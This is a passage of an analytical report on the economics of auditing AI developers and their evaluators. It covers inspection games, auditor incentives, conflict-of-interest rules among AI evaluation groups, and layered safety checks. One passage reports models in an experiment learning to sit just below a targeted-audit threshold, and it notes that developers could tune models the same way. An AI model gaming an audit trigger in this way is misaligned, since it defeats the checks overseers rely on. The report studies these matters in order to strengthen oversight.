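*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for a pair of AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides which answers to challenge. Punishing the solver more harshly reduces auditing and leaves the solver's honesty unchanged. The paper also assumes that the auditor loses something when it challenges an honest answer. If the auditor in the invented example lost $10 million each time it audited an honest developer, perhaps through lawsuits or lost goodwill, it would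 not audit until 25% of reports were false. The paper proposes adjusting both models' rewards throughout training. In a test on programming problems, this reduced the solver's confident wrong answers by as much as 52% compared with the best alternatives.

People don't follow the inspection game exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play it for money in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could gain 5 points by stealing from one another, and others could pay 5 points to inspect them and earn 10 for catching a thief. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher penalty should have left thefts at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%.

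When the penalty rose, inspectors cut back less than the theory predicts. They kept inspecting more than was worthwhile, so thieves stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter people because people do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using findings from mostly British studies. It also concludes that severity may affect offending, but that rewarding law-abiding people is a surer way to reduce it.

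It isn't clear which result applies to AI. Specialist lawyers and risk managers are probably better at anticipating an auditor than students with 30 rounds of practice. But public inspectors may keep auditing out of duty or because the law requires it, in which case a higher penalty would deter as intended. The inspection game is best read as a warning that a penalty can lose its effect if nobody protects the audit budget.

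### Making a promise to audit believable

In the invented example, the auditor gains a lot from being able to make a binding promise. If it can commit to checking slightly more than 20% of "safe" reports, it spends about $1 million a report and no developer lies. Without commitment, it spends the same amount, but 8% of reports are false and go undetected. If each of these costs the auditor the $50 million it could have saved, it loses another $4 million a report on average. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this kind of commitment leadership. The inspector announces a strategy it is bound to follow, and the other side responds.

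Holding an auditor to such a promise is hard for two reasons, according to *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017). If the audits are random, outsiders struggle to tell whether a departure from the agreed frequency is deliberate or due to chance. They may also be unable to see whether the auditor put any effort into the audits that took place.

One remedy is to give the job to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as it would with full powers of commitment if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. The government couldn't achieve the same result by keeping control and promising to meet those totals itself.

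Pollrich instead proposes a mediator. The company reports to the mediator, who picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The auditor sees the contract but not the report, so it stays uncertain enough about the truth to find an audit worthwhile.

A simpler method is to hire the auditors in advance. Their salaries are then due whether or not they work on a given case, so another audit costs little extra and is less tempting to skip. But a fixed staff can do only a limited number of audits.

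### When there are too few auditors

Suppose an evaluator has enough staff for two audits a quarter. If ten developers report that their models are safe, each faces a 20% chance of an audit, which is just enough to deter false reports in the invented example. If 20 report, the chance falls to 10%, and the penalty would have to rise from $80 million to $180 million to have the same effect. A rush of releases can therefore weaken deterrence even if the evaluator's budget stays the same.

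Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, work out how best to use a fixed number of audits. In one example, a regulator gives carbon emissions permits to firms that each want as many as possible. A firm that asks for no more than a cutoff receives a basic allowance without an audit. Firms that ask for more enter a pool from which the regulator draws at random, and larger requests are more likely to be drawn.

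If the regulator draws a firm from the pool for an audit and finds its request honest, the firm gets everything it asked for. If the audit exposes a lie, the firm gets nothing. A firm that isn't audited gets less than it requested, which reduces the benefit of exaggerating. Honest firms therefore welcome an audit. An AI regulator could copy this design by letting a developer release a model to a limited group of users before an audit and to everyone else only after one. When there are very many firms, the solution becomes the same as in ordinary costly state verification.

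A fixed cutoff gives people a reason to stay just below it. Wang and colleagues compared random audits with audits aimed at the most suspicious answers and found the two equally effective per audit. With targeted audits, they also saw a small excess of answers just below the level that triggered an audit, a first sign that the models were learning to evade the rule. A developer could do the same by tuning a model to score just under a published threshold.

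An auditor may also have to check only a sample of a single company's controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who can inspect 8 of 20 controls and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three annual audits, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or about 69%. A 32% chance would deter the developer in the invented example under the $80 million penalty, but not under the $20 million cap, where deterrence requires a 50% chance.

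The book recommends better detection over more auditors. But in its formula, detecting 25% more faults has the same effect as inspecting 25% more controls, so the advice depends on automated tools being cheap. The 69% figure assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, but an auditor whose method can't reveal a certain kind of fault will miss it every year. The audits would also take three years, during which a developer would put out about ten major releases at the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated.

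### When audits are wrong

In Townsend's model, audits always reveal the truth. Real audits can miss a lie, so the auditor has to audit more often. If an audit catches a lie with probability d, the required audit probability in the invented example is 20% divided by d. It rises to 25% when d is 80%, and to 40% when d is 50%. If d is below 20%, even auditing every report won't deter the developer.

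An audit can also wrongly find an honest developer guilty. If this happens in 5% of audits, and the developer loses both the $20 million and the penalty, then with a penalty of $80 million an honest developer's expected loss is 20% × 5% × $100 million, or $1 million. With a penalty of $800 million and correspondingly rarer audits, the expected loss is still $1 million. But the developer now has a smaller chance of losing $820 million, which could bankrupt a small company.

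Duncan and Nolan build this fear into a model of lending in which borrowers dislike risk and know that an audit may contradict a truthful report. The best contract then has smaller penalties, and because smaller penalties deter less, the lender must audit more often. The lender audits every report of a bad enough outcome and no others. Unreliable audits therefore restore the fixed rule of Townsend's original contract, which random audits had seemed to make obsolete. Evaluations of AI are also unreliable, as the disagreement among biology and chemistry experts about Mythos 5.1 showed, so very rare audits with enormous penalties would be a poor model for regulating developers.

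Some errors come from a shortage of data. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies audits of calibration, the match between how confident an AI system is and how often it is right. The smallest mismatch an audit can reliably measure is proportional to the cube root of the ratio of the system's error rate to the number of examples with known answers. Halving that limit takes eight times as many examples. The limit also shrinks more slowly than the error rate, so calibration becomes harder to audit as errors become rarer. With 14,000 examples and the constant of proportionality set to one, the limit is about 0.9 percentage points for a system that errs 1% of the time. For a system that errs 0.1% of the time, it is about 0.4 points, four times the error rate.

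An audit also goes out of date. *The Verification Tax* estimates how long a result lasts by dividing the mismatch an auditor will tolerate by the speed at which the system drifts. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the drift is half a point a month, the result lasts four months. The paper's estimates range from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to carry a validity period, and want readers to stop relying on the finding when that period ends or the system changes significantly. In these models, an audit is therefore closer to a recurring expense than a single payment.

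### Where the models fit AI developers

Costly state verification applies best when a developer reports on its own conduct. The developer knows which tests it ran, how many hours the testers had and whether staff used the model before testing finished. An auditor can check these facts against logs and interviews. A false statement about them is a lie or at least careless, so the prospect of an audit gives the developer a reason to report them accurately.

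Whether a model is safe is a different kind of fact, because the developer may not know it either. A developer that tests carefully and finds nothing may sincerely report that a dangerous model is safe. No penalty can make it disclose a flaw it hasn't found. A penalty that applies only to known flaws could even discourage it from looking.

Besides deterring false reports, an audit may find flaws that developers honestly missed. Suppose 1% of models honestly reported as safe have a flaw that would cause $2 billion of harm, and an audit finds half of these flaws in time. Each audit then prevents an average of $10 million of harm and costs $5 million, so every report is worth auditing. Auditing only 20% of reports would keep developers honest but give up four fifths of this benefit. The case for random audits is therefore strong for claims about procedure but much weaker for claims about the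 safety of the most capable models.

To deter a deliberate lie, the penalty has to be large compared with the developer's gain, regardless of how much harm the model could cause. Deterring a lie that would gain the developer $20 million takes the same audits and penalties whether the model could cause $50 million of damage or $50 billion. But the gain from releasing a leading model early may be far more than $20 million. If it were $1 billion and the penalty remained $80 million, the auditor would have to check 93% of reports.

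Even that assumes the developer can be forced to give up its gain. Customers won in the months before an audit may stay, and experience from early use can't be handed back. If the developer keeps its gain when caught, the required audit probability is G / P, which is 25% in the original example. When the gain is larger than the penalty, no amount of auditing is enough. The fines in current AI bills therefore have to be compared with what a developer earns by releasing first.

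The size of the harm does affect how thoroughly a developer tests, because the developer will weigh the cost of more testing against the losses it would bear itself. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on others. A penalty after the event also does nothing for the people already harmed. For catastrophic risks, the audit therefore has to come before release and be able to block it, which brings back the delay cost that random audits would mostly avoid.

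Developers and the public agree on some things, since a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study this kind of partial agreement using a manager who wants to spend somewhat more than headquarters thinks wise. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the manager spend freely up to a threshold and ask for an audit to go beyond it. It is never optimal to audit in every case, however cheap audits are. If headquarters can't commit to decisions it will later regret, the threshold rule is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

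Many AI developers' policies similarly set lighter checks below a capability threshold and heavier ones above it. But while Halac and Yared's manager knows how much the project needs, a developer often has to run costly tests to find out which side of the threshold its model is on. Someone has to pay for those tests before the rule can save any money.

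## How hard auditors work when the audited company pays

The chance that an audit catches a false report depends on how hard the auditor looks. An auditor that is half as likely to catch a lie must check twice as many reports to deter developers from lying, even though both kinds of check are called audits and may cost the same.

Audit effort, the time and care an auditor puts into a check, is hard to buy because the client can't easily see it. If a developer hires an evaluator to attack its safeguards and the report lists no serious weakness, the report may read much the same whether the safeguards are strong or the evaluator gave up early. Counting hours helps only a little, since a tester can spend a month repeating well-known attacks. An evaluator on a fixed fee also keeps whatever it saves by doing less.

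Even a developer that could see how hard its auditor works would want less effort than the public does. Suppose another week of testing costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of missing a serious flaw by one percentage point. If the flaw would cost the developer $10 million and everyone else $100 million, the developer will decline the extra week because it is worth only $100,000 to the developer, even though it is worth $1.1 million to society as a whole.

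*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes two benefits of a careful audit for managers: better control of their own organisation and credibility with outsiders. But outsiders can't watch the examination, so they judge it by the auditor's name. A client that mainly wants credibility therefore has good reason to hire a well-known auditor and much less reason to pay for work that nobody will see.

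The client usually also decides who gets the next contract. An auditor that reports bad news may be giving up several years of fees.

### The income an auditor hopes to keep

The economist Linda DeAngelo explained in two 1981 papers how future fees give a client power over its auditor. Her argument, as Simunic and Stein describe it, assumes that the first audit of a company takes longest and that later ones are cheaper because the auditor already knows the books. A rival would have to learn them from scratch, so the current auditor can charge somewhat more than its own costs without losing the client.

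Suppose the first audit costs $1.5 million to carry out and each later one costs $1 million, and the auditor can charge $1.1 million a year from the second year on. Over the second to fourth years, it makes a profit of $300,000. Auditors competing for a new client will give up that profit in advance by lowering the first-year fee, so the winner charges $1.2 million for work that costs $1.5 million. Accountants call this low-balling. If the client leaves after the first year, the auditor never recovers its $300,000 loss, so a threat to leave is worth that much to the client as a bargaining tool.

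DeAngelo's second step explains why the threat may fail. An auditor caught pleasing one client can lose the others too, and their future fees serve as what she called a "collateral bond" for its honesty. A simple calculation shows why the number of clients matters. Let n be the number of clients, each worth the same future profit, and let p be the chance that a false report comes to light and costs the auditor all of them. An honest report loses one client and leaves n − 1. A false report leaves (1 − p)n on average. Honesty pays if

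p ≥ 1 / n

A 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep an auditor with 100 clients honest, but with five clients the chance must be 20%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an evaluator that specialises in their models can't build up 100 such clients. On DeAngelo's argument, Accenture should be harder for Anthropic to pressure than a small specialist, because it serves many industries and has far more business to lose from a scandal. The argument assumes that Accenture's other clients would learn of a careless AI evaluation and care enough to leave.

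Simunic and Stein had doubts about the theory itself. By 1986, nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as steeply with experience of a client as the theory requires. They also thought the link between an auditor's size and its ability to find errors was vague. DeAngelo had defined audit quality as the joint probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and then report it. The collateral bond mostly affects whether the auditor reports a breach it has found. An auditor that finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 40%, the same as one that finds 40% and reports them all.

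### What an auditor stands to lose in court

The risk of being sued can give an auditor another reason to work hard. Ronald Dye's *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993) models an auditor who chooses how much care to take. Investors can sue if the audit misses something important and the auditor didn't meet the professional standard. They can collect only what the auditor owns, so a wealthier auditor has more to lose and takes more care.

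As an invented example, suppose an auditor who falls short of the standard faces a 10% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit. An auditor with $10 million can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $1 million. An auditor with $500 million has an expected loss of $50 million. If meeting the standard costs $2 million, only auditors with more than $20 million will meet it.

A stricter standard can then lead some auditors to do less work. If regulators tighten it so that meeting it costs $5 million, auditors with wealth between $20 million and $50 million stop complying and do only as much work as the small amount they could lose justifies. In Dye's model, an auditor's wealth also affects its fee, because investors who rely on a wealthy auditor's report have a valuable claim against the auditor if the report is wrong.

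METR spent about $8 million in 2025. A lawsuit over a catastrophe could destroy an organisation of that size, but the threat of one would give it little more reason to be careful than the threat of a $10 million lawsuit. Neither Dye nor DeAngelo models an auditor who cares about the result for its own sake, though many people probably take jobs at nonprofit evaluators because they do care. How much such motives matter is an empirical question, and the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India.

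### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and files a report with the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

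*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped measurements, much as some accountants sign off steps they have not done.

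With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left 240 under the ordinary system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
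4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. To show how auditors had been filling in their reports, the table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

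| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Rechecks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, but rechecks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that to about 5% but didn't end the cheating, as the remaining gap in the table shows.

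The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants. If it had not been prepared to act, better auditing might have improved the reports but done little to reduce pollution.

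Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. That makes it hard to blame the original results on a few dishonest people, or to credit the improvement to better auditors joining the scheme.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got the first three together and the fourth a year later. Testing every combination of the four would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that pay for accuracy brought a further improvement.

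The changes also seem to have needed one another. Full measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skimping, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the average under the old system. Without rechecks, an auditor could therefore have earned more by taking the higher fee and skipping the work. Rechecks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be known as lenient, since plants could still choose them for it. Random assignment at the old fee would have sent auditors to do work that the fee didn't cover.

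Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. For AI, the main difference is that rechecking is less reliable. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but two teams of experts can attack the same model and reach different conclusions in good faith.

### Bond ratings and exhaust tests

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for a few years borrowers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds.

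Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, because the expected fees were higher or the credit was weaker.

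A higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, and Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before. But the pattern across bonds is what we would expect if fees influenced ratings, and two slightly earlier studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are consistent with it. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored old ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

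Competition among auditors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and limits on test prices left garages with fewer other ways to attract them. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

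The researchers didn't assign competitors to garages at random, so some of the difference could come from other features of the areas where garages cluster. Still, a driver can easily punish a strict garage by switching to another one nearby. More AI evaluators would ease the shortage of specialists, but if developers choose among them, developers could also switch more easily after an unwelcome report.

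### Pay, access and donors in AI evaluation

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money, with METR refusing it and Apollo Research generally asking for it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should earn a fair market price from the organisations they work for. Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A fair price addresses one of the problems in Gujarat, where the fee was too low to pay for the work, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

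The best-known common rules are AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists access to models, pay that depends on results, and the recusal of staff with a conflict of interest among the subjects AEF-1 covers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and declare that the developer had no organisational or financial control over them.

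Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how one evaluator applies these rules. It bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. Transluce may accept developers' money for evaluations but must disclose it, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. In 2025, however, 32% of its revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as personal gifts without conditions.

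In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum called for further conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, repeats the ban on pay that depends on findings and adds that these evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would find that condition hard to meet because it has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool. The forum also asks for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

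The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such rules miss the more important ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links among AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long funded work on AI risks.

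People involved in the forum answered by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's response was a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on the gaps in that document:

- **Jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the correct answer to the question was still "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous four years.
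- **Competitors.** The rule against financial control covers the developer under evaluation. Evaluators must disclose a stake held by a competitor, but the stake doesn't disqualify them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over it.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent this.
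- **Donors.** Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may have stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose.

Future access gives a developer the same kind of power over an evaluator that future fees give a company over its auditor in DeAngelo's argument. METR has no fees to lose, but it would lose much of its purpose, along with its free computing power, if developers stopped giving it access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, but nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

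*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) gives some evidence that control of resources matters to an evaluator's independence. The study covers 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, money and access to models that the tests needed never achieved more than partial independence. The study classifies arrangements and doesn't measure whether anyone skewed a result. It usefully distinguishes a grant, which the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, from credits that a developer can withdraw.

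A contract can remove some of the pressure. GovAI recommends that evaluators agree on their access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't shut them out after a worrying discovery. This protects the current review but doesn't oblige the developer to arrange another one.

The evaluators' best defence is how much they disclose. Bak-Coleman's evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, and Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading full details of the staff member's conflicts. But disclosure helps readers only if they can work out how much to discount an evaluator's reports. Readers who know that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic's employees still can't tell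 whether its reports on OpenAI are harsher as a result.

It isn't clear which way shared donors would bias evaluators' findings. A donor with a large holding in an AI company gains if the company's models look safe, while one who gives out of fear of AI may be more pleased by alarming results. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman reasonably argues that the public may not trust evaluators with such ties, whatever they report. That doesn't show their findings are biased, which would take something like Gujarat's rechecks to establish. Closeness hasn't kept METR from reporting unwelcome facts, such as the several previously unknown vulnerabilities it found in Anthropic's monitoring.

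### Whether reputation offsets the pull of fees

An auditor's reputation is valuable only if people trust its reports, so the auditor has a reason to disappoint a client sometimes. There is some evidence that large accounting firms do this. Reynolds and Francis, in *Does Size Matter?* (2000), found that local offices of the five biggest firms reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the office. If fees had influenced the offices more than reputation did, they should have treated those clients most leniently.

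Audit fees support the same conclusion. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) separates the extra that an auditor charges all its clients from the extra it charges on a particular job. Auditors that generally charged more did better audits, but there was no sign that an unusually high fee on a single job brought better work. Clients can apparently get more careful work by hiring a more expensive auditor, but not reliably by paying their current one more. The evidence was weaker around the time of DeAngelo's papers, and Simunic and Stein judged the early tests of whether big firms did better work suggestive but inconclusive.

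Reputation failed to protect the public in the other industries. Standard & Poor's was famous long before 1974, but its ratings still rose when borrowers began paying for them. In Gujarat and New York, the customers who chose the auditor valued a reputation for leniency. The effect of reputation therefore depends on whose opinion brings the auditor work. Investors may insist on an auditor they trust, while a factory that needs a form for the regulator looks for the cheapest auditor that will pass it.

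AI developers have some reason to want strict evaluators and some reason to want lenient ones. Strictness helps a developer that wants to reassure large customers or governments, because a favourable report from a lenient evaluator wouldn't convince them. But a developer that only has to show that an outside evaluation took place benefits from a lenient evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could take over paying evaluators, but developers would keep their influence over evaluators unless someone else also selected them.

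Concern for reputation also motivates careful work only if mistakes come to light. A company that goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit publicly embarrasses its auditor, but an evaluator that misses a dangerous ability may never find out, because nobody misuses the model or the developer quietly fixes the flaw.

Rechecks could make up for this. By the calculation above, an evaluator with five equally valuable clients stays honest if a false report has at least a 20% chance of being exposed. A second evaluator could reach that level by repeating a random fifth of the first evaluator's assessments, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, if it caught every false report it rechecked. If it caught only half of them, it would have to repeat two fifths of the assessments. The second evaluator would need the same access to the model as the first, so it would also need the developer's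 permission.

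## What a middle layer adds to the layers around it

The value of a check depends on the checks before and after it. An evaluator adds no safety by finding a flaw that somebody has already reported, and adds little by finding one that a later test would have caught before release. To value a middle layer, a developer has to compare how many flaws remain at release with and without it.

### Three layers and one flaw

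In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and three layers of checking, A, B and C, screen for it in turn. A catches 60% of the flawed models, B catches half of the remaining 40, and C catches half of the last 20. Ten flawed models, or 1% of the 1,000, reach the public.

If the developer drops B, all 40 models that A missed go to C, which catches 20 and misses 20. B therefore cuts the share of models that ship with the flaw from 2% to 1%. B catches 20 flawed models but keeps only 10 from shipping, because C would have caught the other 10.

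In general, let f be the share of models with the flaw, and a, b and c the shares that the layers catch. The reduction due to B is

f × (1 − a) × b × (1 − c) = 10% × 40% × 50% × 50% = 1%

Each extra layer stops fewer flawed models because there are fewer left to find. If B were the only check, it would stop 50 flawed models in every 1,000 from reaching the public. Between A and C it stops ten, and a fourth layer as good as B would stop five more, probably at about the same cost. Catching a flaw early can also make it easier to fix and can protect employees who use the model before release, but the formula leaves out those benefits.

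The table shows how many flawed models remain after each layer and what happens if B is less useful than it looks.

| Situation | Left after A | Left after B | Left after C | Share of all models shipped with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| No B | 40 | – | 20 | 2% |
| B shares A's blind spots | 40 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| A's staff relax because B exists | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 1.25% |
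| Shared blind spots and relaxed staff | 50 | 40 | 20 | 2% |

### Shared blind spots

The 1% figure assumes that B is as good at finding the flaws A missed as the ones A caught. If both layers use similar tests, B will tend to miss the same flaws. In the third row, B catches only 20% of what A missed, or eight of 40 models, so 1.6% of models ship with the flaw.

A test of B on its own wouldn't reveal this problem. If B catches 42 of the 60 flawed models that A catches and eight of the 40 that A misses, it still catches 50 out of 100. The developer would have to look at the two layers' results together to see the overlap.

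Two teams' results can overlap even if the teams never meet, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy to find and half are hard. If team A catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, it catches 60 in all, and 35 of the 40 it misses are hard. A second team that catches 80% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones would find 50 of the original 100, but only 11 of the 40 that team A missed, or about 28%.

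Software engineers have studied the same problem. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) note that many studies measure how well a single technique finds faults, but few consider several together. They show that how well a combination works depends on how good each technique is and how much the techniques depend on one another.

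### Relying on the next check

B may also change how hard A's staff work. If they relax because somebody else will check the model later, and A's catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, then 1.25% of models ship with the flaw. B is still useful, since A's catch rate would have to fall to 20% to cancel B's benefit. But if B also shares A's blind spots, a fall to 50% is enough to cancel it. The developer then pays for three layers, and 2% of models ship with the flaw, the same as with A and C alone.

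The staff could have a sensible reason to relax. If C is the only later check, a flaw that A misses has a 50% chance of getting through. Adding B lowers that chance to 25%, so an extra catch by A is half as likely to change what reaches the public.

Experiments have found this kind of reliance in people who check the same thing at the same time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews several of these experiments. In two aviation studies, pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulated chemical plants, people cross-checked fewer automated decisions when they had a partner, and in one study the pair together checked no more than one person working alone. Layers of AI testing mostly run one after another, so the size of the effect may differ.

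The decline may also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so it shrinks as the AI improves. Even for a fully rational worker, a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can change which option is best. A team that has come to trust the next layer could likewise suddenly stop checking carefully.

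But a later check can also make earlier staff work harder, as the rechecks of auditors' readings in Gujarat probably did. B is more likely to do this if the developer asks why A missed each flaw that B finds.

### Which check to run first

In the basic example, reordering the three layers wouldn't change how many flawed models ship, but it could change the cost, because a model that fails an early check may not need the later ones. The classical rule is to divide each test's cost by the chance that it stops the process and start with the lowest ratio. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers proved this independently in different settings during the 1960s.

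Comparing two tests shows why the rule works. Let c₁ and c₂ be their costs, and q₁ and q₂ the chances that they stop the process. Running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, and running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Test 1 should go first if

c₁ / q₁ < c₂ / q₂

An automated test that takes 10 hours and stops 5% of models has a ratio of 200 (10 / 0.05). An expert review that takes 300 hours and stops 10% has a ratio of 3,000 (300 / 0.10). Running the automated test first takes an average of 295 hours per model, compared with 309 if the expert review comes first.

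*Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) describes this kind of problem, in which testing ends at the first failure and each test has a known, independent chance of passing. AI developers often fix a model and test it again, which adds costs that the rule ignores. Some checks also have a fixed place in the order, since nobody can monitor public use before release.

The best order can change when layers miss the same flaws. If C costs twice as much as B and each catches half of all flaws, B should go before C. But if B finds only eight of the 40 flaws that A missed while C finds 20, C costs less per flaw found and should go before B.

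The rule also changes if a single pass is enough. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of this research, explains that the tester should then divide each test's cost by its chance of passing. A developer that needs only one favourable report would therefore start with a cheap, lenient evaluator. This gives regulators a good reason not to let developers stop at the first pass.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives costs for three successive checks in a real AI system. The system repeatedly rewrites the instructions of other AI systems, which do work such as reviewing contracts, and each proposed change has to pass three gates:

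1. Mechanical checks count the edits and search for forbidden instructions, at almost no cost.
2. An AI grader reads the change, which takes about 10,000 tokens.
3. The system applies the change and reruns the full set of tests, which takes tens of millions of tokens. If performance has dropped, it reverses the change.

The third gate reversed six changes in about 50 rounds, or roughly 12%. The AI grader costs about a thousandth as much, so by the classical rule it belongs before the third gate even if it rejects only one change in 8,000. The costs come from a single run and show only the order of magnitude, but the gap is so wide that the grader would still belong before the third gate even if the estimates were far off.

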